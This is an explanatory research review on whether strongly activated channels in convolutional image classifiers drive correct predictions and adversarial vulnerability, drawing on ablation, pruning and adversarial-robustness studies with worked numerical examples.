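# Do high-activation channels matter more for correct classification, and do they explain adversarial vulnerability?

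## Channels, activation size and adversarial examples

An image classifier assigns a picture to a class, such as "cat" or "automobile", from a fixed list. Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which pass the picture through a series of layers. Each layer has a set of learned filters, and each filter's output is a channel. For any given picture, some channels respond strongly and others weakly or not at all.

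Researchers have asked whether the channels that respond strongly contribute most to correct image classification, and whether images altered on purpose to fool the classifier succeed by disturbing those channels. The two answers can differ, even though a channel that matters for the right answer seems an obvious target for attack. The arithmetic of a network's last layer shows why.

### From a channel to a class score

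At every position of its input, a filter multiplies its weights with the patch of values around that position and adds up the products. The network then replaces any negative result with zero, a step known as the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. In the notation of Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, slightly simplified, the value of channel k at position (i, j) is

fₖ(i, j) = max(wₖ · x(i, j), 0)

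where wₖ is the filter and x(i, j) the patch. The whole grid of these values is the channel. Some papers call it a feature map or a unit.

Lin and colleagues also proposed a simple way to reduce the grid to one number, global average pooling. For a channel of height H and width W, the pooled activation is

aₖ = (1 / HW) · Σ fₖ(i, j)

with the sum running over all positions. This average is the usual measure of a channel's activation magnitude, and Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, use it in the same form. It discards location. On a four-by-four grid, a channel with the value 8 in one corner and zero elsewhere gets a pooled activation of 0.5, and so does a channel with a faint 0.5 everywhere.

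A linear layer then turns the pooled activations into class scores. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) compute the score of a class by multiplying each channel's activation by its weight for that class and adding up the results. They sum each channel's activations over positions where others average them, which only rescales the weights, and they omit the constant bias term. The network predicts the class with the highest score. ResNet-18, which is used repeatedly in this research, has 512 channels in its penultimate layer, so with ten classes its last layer has 5,120 weights.

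To see whether the true class beats a particular rival, subtract one score from the other:

margin = Σₖ (weight for true class − weight for rival) · aₖ

A positive margin means the true class scores higher than the other class. The two weights affect the margin only through their difference, so a channel that adds equally to "dog" and "cat" does not help tell them apart, however active it is.

### Adversarial examples and how researchers test against them

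An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the model misclassifies it. Normally, the attacker may change each pixel by no more than a set amount, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, this limit is usually 8/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change every pixel at once by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range.

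The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes how the loss, a measure of the classifier's error, changes with each pixel value. The attacker then moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss and clips any value that has left the budget back to its limit. PGD-20 repeats these steps twenty times.

Adversarial training uses the same procedure as a defence. At each training step, the developer makes new adversarial examples and trains the network on them. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) formulates this as a min-max problem, in which the attacker chooses the perturbation that maximises the loss and the developer chooses the network weights that minimise the resulting loss. The paper's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test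 images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Its robust accuracy, the share of images it classified correctly under attack, was 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

Both tests used the same network and differed only in how long the attack ran, so a robust accuracy means little unless the attack is named. Even a long attack can miss an adversarial example. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten 8 that a small network still classified correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of ten starting points. Exhaustive search found a perturbation of the same size that made the network classify it as a 2.

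AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks meant to reduce this problem. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined two improved versions of PGD with another gradient-based attack and one that needs no gradients. They tested more than 50 published models, and 13 had robust accuracy more than 10% below the published figure. They offered AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

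Gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless to the attacker without making the model more resistant, is a common cause of inflated figures. In an example from Croce and Hein, multiplying all class scores by a large constant leaves every decision the same, but the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero and PGD stalls. When they divided the scores of one published defence by a constant, PGD started to work again. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on masking. They broke six of those completely and the other in part. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that a recent defence still had significant masking, which two existing tests would have exposed.

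The remedy is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they chose, although most of the original papers had already included adaptive attacks. They concluded that such attacks cannot be automated, which may be too strong, because *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a search tool that found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 10 of 24 defences. An AutoAttack figure for a new defence is best read as an upper limit on its robustness.

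### Four channels

Suppose a last layer has only four channels and only one other class scores close to the true class. The table gives each channel's activation on one picture and the difference between its weights for the two classes. The last two columns show the margin after the channel is removed and the change in that channel alone that would reduce the margin to zero.

| Channel | Activation | Weight, true minus rival | Contribution | Margin without it | Change that erases the margin |
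|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | none possible |
| 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 | fall of 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 2.4 | rise of 2.5 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | 2.0 | rise of 1.33 |

The contributions add up to a margin of 2.0, so the classifier is right. Removing channel 1, the most active, lowers the margin by 0.4, and the classification stays correct. Removing channel 2, which is half as active, lowers the margin by 2.0 and produces a tie. Removing channel 3 raises the margin, because that channel increased the rival class's score.

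Channel 4 has zero activation, so removing it changes nothing. Yet raising its activation by 1.4 lowers the margin by 2.1 and flips the decision. Lowering channel 1 alone cannot flip the decision, because its activation would have to fall by 20 and the ReLU stops it at zero after a fall of 4. In general, a channel that supports the true class can lose no more than it currently contributes, but the ReLU sets no limit on how much a channel that opposes the true class can lower the margin.

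In a linear layer, a channel's contribution is its weight times its activation, while its sensitivity, the effect of a small change in the channel, is its weight alone. Ranked by activation, the channels in this example are ordered 1, 2, 3, 4. Ranked by the size of their weights, they are ordered 4, 2, 3, 1. These numbers are invented to show that the rankings can differ. Finding out how often they do requires measurements on trained networks.

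Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the same distinction with two investments. Their model of future capital is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. An extra dollar adds $10 if it goes into the second investment and only $1.05 if it goes into the first. But if someone invests $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first contributes $105,000 to the final sum and the second contributes $10,000. (The paper misprints the last figure as 1,000, but its total of 115,000 is correct.) Ancona and colleagues connect sensitivity with adversarial perturbations, and contribution with explaining how the presence of a feature affected the output. They call the sensitivity measure "local" and the contribution measure "global". *Feature Attribution from First Principles*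 (2025) uses these labels the other way round, so the formula is a more reliable way to tell which measure a paper means.

The word "importance" also has several meanings. Ablation sets a channel's output to zero and measures the resulting loss, which in the last layer equals the channel's contribution. Zhou and colleagues use "importance" for the weight itself. *CIFS* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines a channel's relevance as the gradient of a class score with respect to its activation, which in the last layer is again the weight. Two studies can therefore rank the same channels by "importance" and disagree without either being wrong. Importance is harder to define in earlier layers. Ancona and colleagues prove that the attribution methods they study can account for the removal of every possible group of features only where the model behaves linearly. Where it does not, the effect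 of removing ten channels together need not equal the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

### How far an attacker can move a channel

Sensitivity gives the damage per unit of change. It leaves open how much change an attacker can produce.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, consider a linear model whose every input the attacker controls directly. If each of n inputs can change by up to ε and the weights have average magnitude m, the output can shift by ε · m · n. This shift does not depend on the size of the original signal. Many tiny changes that line up with the weights can outweigh other signals of, in their words, "much greater amplitude".

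An attacker on an image classifier can't control the last layer directly. The attacker changes pixels, and the earlier layers determine how all 512 channels change together. Channel 4 in the example has the largest weight, but the attacker can't exploit it if no picture within the budget activates it. A pooled activation of exactly zero means that the filter's sum was zero or negative at every position. If the sums are well below zero, a small change to the picture leaves the activation at zero, and the attacker can't tell from the gradient that the channel could be used.

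Gowal and colleagues bound this reachable change using interval bound propagation. The method starts from the range that the budget allows each pixel and computes, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value each activation could take. At the last layer, it combines these ranges with the weight differences, using the low end for channels that favour the true class and the high end for channels that favour the rival.

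Suppose the pixel budget lets channel 1 range from 3 to 5, channel 2 from 1.5 to 2.5, channel 3 from 0.2 to 0.8 and channel 4 from 0 to 1. Channel 1 has the widest range but can reduce the true class's margin over a rival class by only 0.1. Channel 2 can reduce it by 0.5, channel 3 by 0.24 and channel 4 by 1.5. The worst-case margin is −0.34. If channel 4 could reach only 0.5, the worst-case margin would be 0.41 and no permitted perturbation could make this rival win.

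These bounds are conservative because they let every channel reach its worst value at once, which may not be possible with any single altered image. A positive worst case is a guarantee, but a negative one shows only that there is no guarantee.

We cannot determine the reachable change from the weights, and a linear approximation of the whole network is a poor substitute for measuring it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports significant non-linear behaviour even within small perturbations of an image, and more of it in the adversarial direction than in random ones. This finding counts against Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples in deep networks, but it does not affect the sum in the last layer, which is linear by construction.

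### Three claims

The experiments on channels and robustness bear on three claims:

- Active channels contribute more than quiet ones to correct predictions.
- Attacks work mainly by disturbing those active channels.
- Protecting or adjusting them makes a model robust.

Even if the most active channels matter most for correct classification, they need not explain adversarial vulnerability. Bai and colleagues write that channels contribute differently to the prediction and "thus have different levels of vulnerabilities", but the second claim does not follow from the first, and their own measurements show attacks switching on normally quiet channels. If the weight difference of channel 1 in the example rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the contributions become 2.4, 2.0, −0.4 and 0, and the margin is 4.0. The two most active channels now provide all the support for the true class, with the more active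 one contributing more. An attacker who can raise channel 4 by 2.7 still flips the decision without changing any channel that was already active.

Research on features in general also suggests that a feature's usefulness on ordinary images does not determine how well it withstands attack. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial examples to patterns in the data that are highly predictive but brittle. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some adversarial examples do not directly use these brittle features and look more like flaws specific to one set of weights.

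Even if attacks did mainly disturb the active channels, protecting those channels would not necessarily make a model robust. In the original example, an attack that lowers channel 2 by 1.8 and raises channel 4 by 0.2 reduces the margin to −0.1, and nearly all of that drop comes from channel 2, an active channel. If a defence holds channel 2 at its original value, this attack fails, but an attacker who knows about the defence can still succeed by raising channel 4 alone by 1.4. Measurements under one attack show only which channels that attack changed, and other attacks within the budget may change different ones. The size of a channel's change can also mislead, because channel 1 could fall by 3 and lower the true class's score by only 0.3.

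A successful defence would not prove that the active channels were the weak point, since adversarial training raises robust accuracy without singling out any channel. Yan and colleagues hypothesise that suppressing channels that oppose the predicted class, and scaling the rest by their relevance, improves robustness. Higher accuracy under attack would support this only if the gain persists under adaptive attacks, because rescaling channels also changes the gradients that standard attacks use.

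## Removing channels to see which ones a classifier needs

The most direct way to test whether a trained network needs a channel is to ablate it and measure how much accuracy drops. Ablation works in any layer, including early ones where the simple sum of weights times activations does not apply.

The first large ablation study found that channels with a strong preference for one class mattered no more than others. Later studies measured the drop in accuracy for each class separately and reached a different conclusion.

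### Class selectivity and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, ablated units in a fully connected network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes). A unit is a single neuron in the first network and a whole channel in the other two.

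They tested whether a unit's class selectivity predicts how much the network suffers without it. For each channel, they averaged the activation over all positions and then over all test images of each class. From these averages they computed

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the average for the class that activates the channel most and μ_rest is the average over all other classes. A channel that responds equally to every class scores 0, and a channel that responds to only one class scores 1.

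Selectivity differs from activation magnitude. A channel that averages 8 on cats and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.6, and so does one that averages 0.08 and 0.02. A channel that averages 8 on every class is more active than either, but its selectivity is 0. Findings about selective channels therefore apply only indirectly to strongly active ones.

On MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, close to zero. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. On ImageNet, removing highly selective channels was no more harmful than removing unselective ones. Mutual information, which measures how much a unit's output reveals about the class, was also generally a poor predictor of the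 damage. Morcos and colleagues concluded that explaining a network through its most selective units may be misleading.

They also removed units cumulatively, in random order, until accuracy fell to chance. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could learn only by memorising, lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, all trained on correct labels, the five that generalised best tolerated more removal than the five that generalised worst. Batch normalisation, a training technique that standardises each channel's activations, also made networks more tolerant. Because the order of removal was random, these results measure how much a network depends on its channels in general but do not identify which channels are important.

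The value at which the researcher fixes a removed channel also matters. On CIFAR-10, Morcos and colleagues found that fixing channels at their average activation did significantly more damage than fixing them at zero, so they used zero throughout. This may be because a selective channel is normally at zero. Suppose a channel has an activation of 2 on one class in ten and 0 on the other nine, so its average is 0.2. Fixing it at zero changes the network's response to only one class, while fixing it at 0.2 changes the response to all ten, because the other nine now receive a small false activation. These false activations add up as more channels are removed.

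This result does not always hold. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) found a few cases in fully connected networks where fixing neurons at their average was slightly less harmful than setting them to zero.

Amjad and colleagues also questioned the finding on selectivity. They ranked neurons by mutual information and by their own measure of selectivity, then removed them cumulatively from the top or the bottom of the ranking. When they ranked the whole MNIST network at once, removing the neurons with the least mutual information did more harm than removing neurons at random, in line with Morcos and colleagues. When they ranked each layer separately, removing the most informative or selective neurons generally did the most harm in networks with ReLU.

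Amjad and colleagues argue that deeper layers contain more selective neurons but also more redundant ones. Neurons in the first layer detect general features, so they score low on selectivity, but every later layer relies on them. Removing neurons from the whole network in order from least to most informative therefore removes the first layer first. They call this an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled.

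Pooling can't be the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues also calculated correlations layer by layer and still found no correlation in the later layers. Two differences in method may explain the rest of the disagreement. Morcos and colleagues used batch normalisation in their convolutional networks, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks trained that way. Morcos and colleagues also correlated selectivity with the effect of removing one unit at a time, while Amjad and colleagues removed many together.

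### Damage to single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) argued in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy is too coarse a measure of a channel's importance. They removed channels from the convolutional networks AlexNet and ResNet-18, trained on either ImageNet or Places, a collection of scene photographs in 365 classes. They agreed that no single channel matters much overall. In the three AlexNet layers they plotted for Places, removing any one channel lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 percentage point.

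Accuracy on individual classes fell much more. One channel in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on the "youth hostel" class by 23 points and on "bedroom" by 15. Each class has the same number of test images, so losing 23 points in one of the 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Youth hostels and bedrooms together account for about half of the overall loss.

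Other channels in the bed channel's layer also mattered for particular classes. For more than half of the channels in that layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing a channel that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points.

With 365 classes, the largest change can look impressive by chance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, each a mixture of all the channels in the layer, and recorded the damage to the worst-hit class. Removing single channels did more damage than removing random mixtures, so the network does concentrate information about particular classes in individual channels. Training can weaken this concentration. When Zhou and colleagues used dropout, randomly switching off half of the layer's channels during training, removing any one channel did much less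 damage, but overall accuracy was 2% lower.

They also removed channels greedily, choosing at each step the channel whose removal would most reduce accuracy on a given class. Removing five channels this way lowered accuracy on the chosen class by about 28 points, averaged over all classes, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number at random had a negligible effect.

Finally, they measured which properties of a channel predict the damage from removing it. Removing more selective channels tended to reduce overall accuracy less but hurt the worst-hit class more. They report the first correlation as positive and the second as negative because a larger loss of accuracy counts as a lower number. They also tested the weight norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of a filter's weights and a common criterion for deciding which channels to prune. Removing channels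 with larger norms tended to do more damage by both measures.

These results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues. A selective channel supports only a few classes, so removing it barely changes average accuracy, even if accuracy on those classes falls sharply. Removing a less selective channel can reduce accuracy slightly on many classes, which lowers the average more.

Other studies also find a mix of specialised and shared units. *Linking in Style* (2024) examined the 2,048 units in a hidden layer of a ResNet-50 by changing each one, generating the corresponding image and classifying it. Changing some units shifted the predicted probability of a single class by more than 0.15 on average, and changing a few units did so for several classes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) trained a very small network on MNIST, with 20 neurons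 in its first hidden layer. Removing one neuron lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points and severely impaired recognition of four digits. Removing another lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, mostly because of errors on the digit 1, and four of the 20 had little effect when removed.

Removing a single channel has little effect on overall accuracy partly because of the network's size. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that removing single parameters from large networks changes accuracy by little more than noise.

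### Twenty channels out of 512

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, tested how much the recognition of a class depends on a small group of channels. They used VGG-16, another convolutional network, trained on Places. For each class, they removed each of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer, one at a time, and ranked them by how much the removal hurt recognition of that class. They ranked the channels using training images, then measured the effect of removing groups of them using separate validation images. This guards against choosing channels that happen to matter only for the images used in the final measurement. Zhou and colleagues do not describe this precaution for their greedy search.

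They measure accuracy for a single class by how well the network separates that class, such as ski resorts, from all other scenes. The two groups count equally, so chance is 50%. The table gives their results for "ski resort".

| Channels in the last convolutional layer | Accuracy, ski resort against the rest | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Without the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
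| Without the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

A network that never predicted "ski resort" would score 50% on the two-way measure. If the network rarely predicts "ski resort" for other scenes, a score of 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, and a score of 53.5% means about 7%. The four most important channels respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

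The pattern held across all 365 classes. Removing the 20 most important channels for a class lowered its two-way accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6% on average.

Twenty channels are about 4% of the layer's 512. Each of the 365 classes has its own top 20, so the average channel is among the top 20 for about 14 classes. Bau and colleagues found that different classes rely on different combinations of channels, and that the channels important to many classes were the ones that best matched a recognisable concept, such as snow or an airplane. Removing the ski resort channels lowers accuracy only a little for most other classes, presumably because each of them loses only a few of its own top 20.

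The 20 channels kept are nearly enough to tell a ski resort from other scenes, but a network reduced to them is right only 2.1% of the time when it must choose among all 365 classes. Choosing the right class also depends on the channels that support the other classes. Some channels count against the right class, which is why removing the least important channels could raise a class's accuracy, much as removing channel 3 raised the margin in the four-channel example.

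### Channels that can replace each other

A useful channel can appear unimportant if another channel does the same work. Meyes and colleagues found pairs of neurons where removing both did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. For one pair, the network still classified more than half of the images of the digit 6 correctly when either neuron was removed alone, but misclassified them when both were removed.

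Amjad and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale in a network trained on CIFAR-10. In a layer of 500 neurons, they had to remove about 250 to destroy the network's ability to classify, yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy. Removing neurons one at a time would have made nearly all of them look dispensable. They also describe the opposite case, in which two neurons provide no information about the class separately but determine it together. This happens, for example, when the class depends on whether exactly one of the two is active.

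Ablation also tests only the trained network, which may have learned to rely on selective channels even if it could have managed without them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding a term to the training loss that rewards or penalises selectivity. In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering the average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In a smaller ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not reduce accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 reduced accuracy by roughly 2 points. Raising selectivity above its natural level reduced accuracy in every network they tried.

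A network could satisfy such a penalty and still keep the same class information by spreading it over combinations of channels. Leavitt and Morcos looked for the most selective combination in each layer and found that the selectivity of these combinations had generally fallen too, but had stayed about the same in the last two convolutional layers. Near the output, the networks seem to have kept their class information but stopped storing it in single channels. These results do not contradict those of Bau and colleagues, who studied a network trained in the ordinary way. They show that ordinary training leads networks to rely on a few selective channels, although accurate classification does not require this.

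Leavitt and Morcos (2020) used the same training method to study robustness in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*. Less selective networks coped better with ordinary corruptions such as noise and blur. Reducing selectivity raised mean accuracy on corrupted Tiny ImageNet images from 13.5% to 17%. Under adversarial attack, however, more selective networks kept more of their accuracy, and adversarial training with PGD also raised selectivity. These results are early evidence against the idea that concentrating class information in a few channels makes a network easy to attack.

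This evidence is weaker than it looks because the only attacks tested were PGD and a one-step version of it. The PGD steps were so small that runs of 600 steps or fewer could not use the whole perturbation budget. The paper checks for gradient masking and concludes that it does not fully explain the effect, so masking may still explain part of it.

### Are the needed channels the active ones?

Each class depends heavily on a few channels, but the ablation studies do not show that these are the most active ones. Zhou et al. and Bau et al. ranked channels by how much removing them hurt classification. A channel with moderate activation can top that ranking, as channel 2 did in the four-channel example.

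There is some evidence that channels that are more active for a class also matter more for classifying it. Bau and colleagues report that most of the channels important to a class tend to be more active when that class is present. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which class would lose the most accuracy if a channel were removed, using only the channel's selectivity for each class. On networks it had not seen, it predicted the right class out of 365 in 38% of cases. This is far above chance, but the prediction was still wrong for most channels.

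In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) identified units that respond selectively to faces, bodies, scenes or words in networks trained without class labels. Removing each group caused a distinct recognition deficit. This is closer to a test of active channels because the units were chosen by their responses. However, a unit had to respond more to one category than to others, so high activation alone would not qualify it.

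Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, compared activation with contribution in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They estimated how much each channel raised or lowered the top class score for each image, then searched for groups of channels that tend to contribute together. For each class, they picked the group that matched it best and removed that group's leading channels. They did the same with groups of channels that tend to be active together. Both methods impaired recognition of the target class, but eliminating recognition completely took fewer channels when the groups were based on contribution. Activation is therefore a usable but less efficient guide to the channels a class needs. One reason Melander and colleagues give is that a highly active channel can lower the class score.

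A channel that is active for every class can also matter little, and the last layer's arithmetic shows why. Let d be the difference between the channel's weights for the true class and a rival, a its activation on one image and ā its average activation over all images. Removing the channel lowers the margin by

- d · a, if the researcher fixes the channel at zero
- d · (a − ā), if the researcher fixes it at its average

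The first quantity is small when d is small, as it was for channel 1 in the four-channel example. A channel that responds to something all the classes share, such as a textured background, may have similar weights for each class.

The second quantity is small when the activation hardly varies. Suppose a channel has an activation of 4 on every image and a weight difference of 1. Fixing it at zero lowers every margin by 4, which could ruin the classifier's accuracy. Fixing it at its average changes nothing, because the average is also 4. The channel adds a constant that favours one class over the other, and adjusting the bias term could replace it. Ablation to zero would rank this channel as important even though it carries no information about the image.

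This reasoning applies only near the output. In an early layer, a channel that detects edges responds to pictures of every class, but later layers use the positions of those edges, which differ from picture to picture. Averaging over positions hides those differences. Morcos and colleagues found that channels in early layers were less selective than those in later layers, and that removing the early ones did more damage.

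## Ranking channels by the size of their activations or weights

Engineers often prune a trained network, deleting some of its channels to make it smaller and faster. Ablating every channel to find which ones the network can work without takes a long time, so many pruning methods instead delete the channels with the smallest activations or weights. Studies that compare these rankings with ablation results are the most direct test of whether the size of a channel's activations or weights predicts its importance.

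### Checking cheap rankings against ablation

Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, removed each channel of a network in turn and recorded the change in the loss. They ranked the channels by the absolute change and called this ranking the oracle. A channel can therefore count as important even if removing it lowers the loss. In their test, pruning in this order preserved more accuracy than pruning by the signed change. The oracle for VGG-16 requires 4,224 evaluations on the training images, one for each convolutional channel.

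They compared the oracle with several cheaper scores. Two of these measure size: the channel's mean activation over all positions and images, and the mean squared weight of its filter. Another, the Taylor score, estimates the oracle's result without removing anything. If C is the loss and h is a channel's activation, setting h to zero changes the loss by roughly

C(h = 0) − C(h) ≈ −(∂C/∂h) · h

This approximation treats the loss as a straight line between the two points. The score is the absolute value of the product:

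Taylor score = |(∂C/∂h) · h|

To score a channel, Molchanov and colleagues multiply each activation by its gradient, average the products over all positions, take the absolute value, and then average over images. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the gradients for every channel at once.

In the four-channel example, if the margin replaces the loss, the product is each channel's contribution, so the Taylor score ranks channel 2 first, as ablation did.

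Activation size also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose we multiply a filter's weights and bias by ten and divide the next layer's weights for that channel by ten. The channel's activation is now ten times larger, but a ReLU network still computes the same function. The channel moves up any ranking by activation or filter weights, but its Taylor score stays the same because the gradient is ten times smaller.

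The table shows how well three of the scores agreed with the oracle within each layer, measured by Spearman's rank correlation. This correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The bird and flower networks were trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on photographs of 200 bird species or 102 flower species.

| Network and images | Filter weights | Mean activation | Taylor score |
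|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| VGG-16, birds | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.58 |

Mean activation ranks channels moderately well in the four fine-tuned networks but is nearly useless in the ImageNet network, where filter weights do almost as well as the Taylor score. One possible reason is that a network fine-tuned on birds still has filters for cars and furniture. Those filters rarely respond to birds, so low activation identifies them, but their weights may still be large from the earlier training. A network trained only on ImageNet has no filters left over from earlier training. This explanation is a guess, and the reversal appears in only one network.

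Agreement also varied with depth. In VGG-16 fine-tuned on birds, the correlation for mean activation was highest in the last convolutional layer, at 0.77, equal to that of the Taylor score, but only 0.41 in the sixth layer. Filter weights reached 0.57 in the second layer but only 0.21 in the last.

Low activation is more informative at the bottom of the ranking. Among the 10% of channels with the lowest Taylor scores, the score followed activation much more closely than it followed the gradient. This is partly automatic, since the score is the product of activation and gradient. Molchanov and colleagues found that adding mean activation to the Taylor score barely improved agreement with the oracle, so activation size adds little information beyond the product.

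Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, later replaced the activation in the score with the weights and squared the result. On ResNets and DenseNets trained on ImageNet, the new score's estimated rank correlation with the oracle exceeded 0.93. They found that choices based on weight size alone differed significantly from the oracle's.

A unit with low activity can matter a great deal if later operations amplify its signal. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) describes a small recurrent network that predicts a time series, in which one node had almost negligible activity but made a large contribution to the output. The network isn't an image classifier, so this shows only that such a mismatch is possible.

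### Channels that are mostly zero

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Network Trimming*, ranked units by their average percentage of zeros (APoZ), the share of a unit's outputs that equal zero after the ReLU, counted over all positions and validation images. In VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, APoZ averaged 31% in the second convolutional layer and 93% in the last. Across the network, 631 channels and fully connected neurons had an APoZ above 90%.

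Hu and colleagues removed 24 of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer and 619 of the 4,096 neurons in the layer after it. Top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the true class is among the five highest-scoring classes, fell from 88.4% to 85.9%. Retraining then raised it to 90.3%. The original network got no extra training, so removing channels and neurons may not explain the whole gain over 88.4%.

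Trimming eight layers at once reduced top-5 accuracy to 46.7%, although retraining restored it to 89.6%. The mostly inactive units had therefore contributed to accuracy, but the remaining units could learn to compensate for their removal. A channel that responds to only one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes is zero on about 99.9% of images, yet per-class ablation shows that such a channel can matter a great deal for its class. In Molchanov and colleagues' comparison, APoZ's correlation with the oracle was between 0.35 and 0.54 in the fine-tuned networks and −0.06 in the ImageNet network.

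### Pruning comparisons from 2024 to 2026

Recent work still tends to favour the Taylor score over weight size. *AgenticPruner* (2026) used three scores to prune a ResNet-50 to about the same amount of computation. After fine-tuning, the network pruned by Taylor score reached 77.0% accuracy, against 75.9% and 75.1% for two measures of weight size. Before fine-tuning, all three networks were below 0.2% accuracy.

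Results after retraining are weak evidence about which channels the original network used. Feng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, trained 37,000 models to test whether a low loss immediately after pruning predicts good performance after retraining. The correlation was negligible for networks the size of a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 or larger. Good performance after retraining shows that the network can learn to do without the removed channels, but it may have relied on them before pruning. The oracle comparison is better evidence of what a trained network uses.

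Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, tested activation size directly on three networks trained on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. They measured activation size as the root mean square of a channel's output. They removed between 10% and 95% of the channels, retrained briefly and combined the accuracies at different levels of compression into one score, where higher is better.

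| Ranking | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation size | 0.243 | 0.140 | 0.320 |
| Filter weights | 0.393 | 0.563 | 0.313 |
| Taylor score | 0.349 | 0.482 | 0.329 |
| Random | 0.614 | 0.523 | 0.285 |

Pruning by activation size did far worse than random pruning on two of the three networks. Pruning by Taylor score also did worse than random on those two, which suggests a problem with the comparison. Safaai and colleagues applied a single threshold to the whole network, so a layer with small scores could lose nearly all its channels. Random pruning spreads the losses more evenly across layers.

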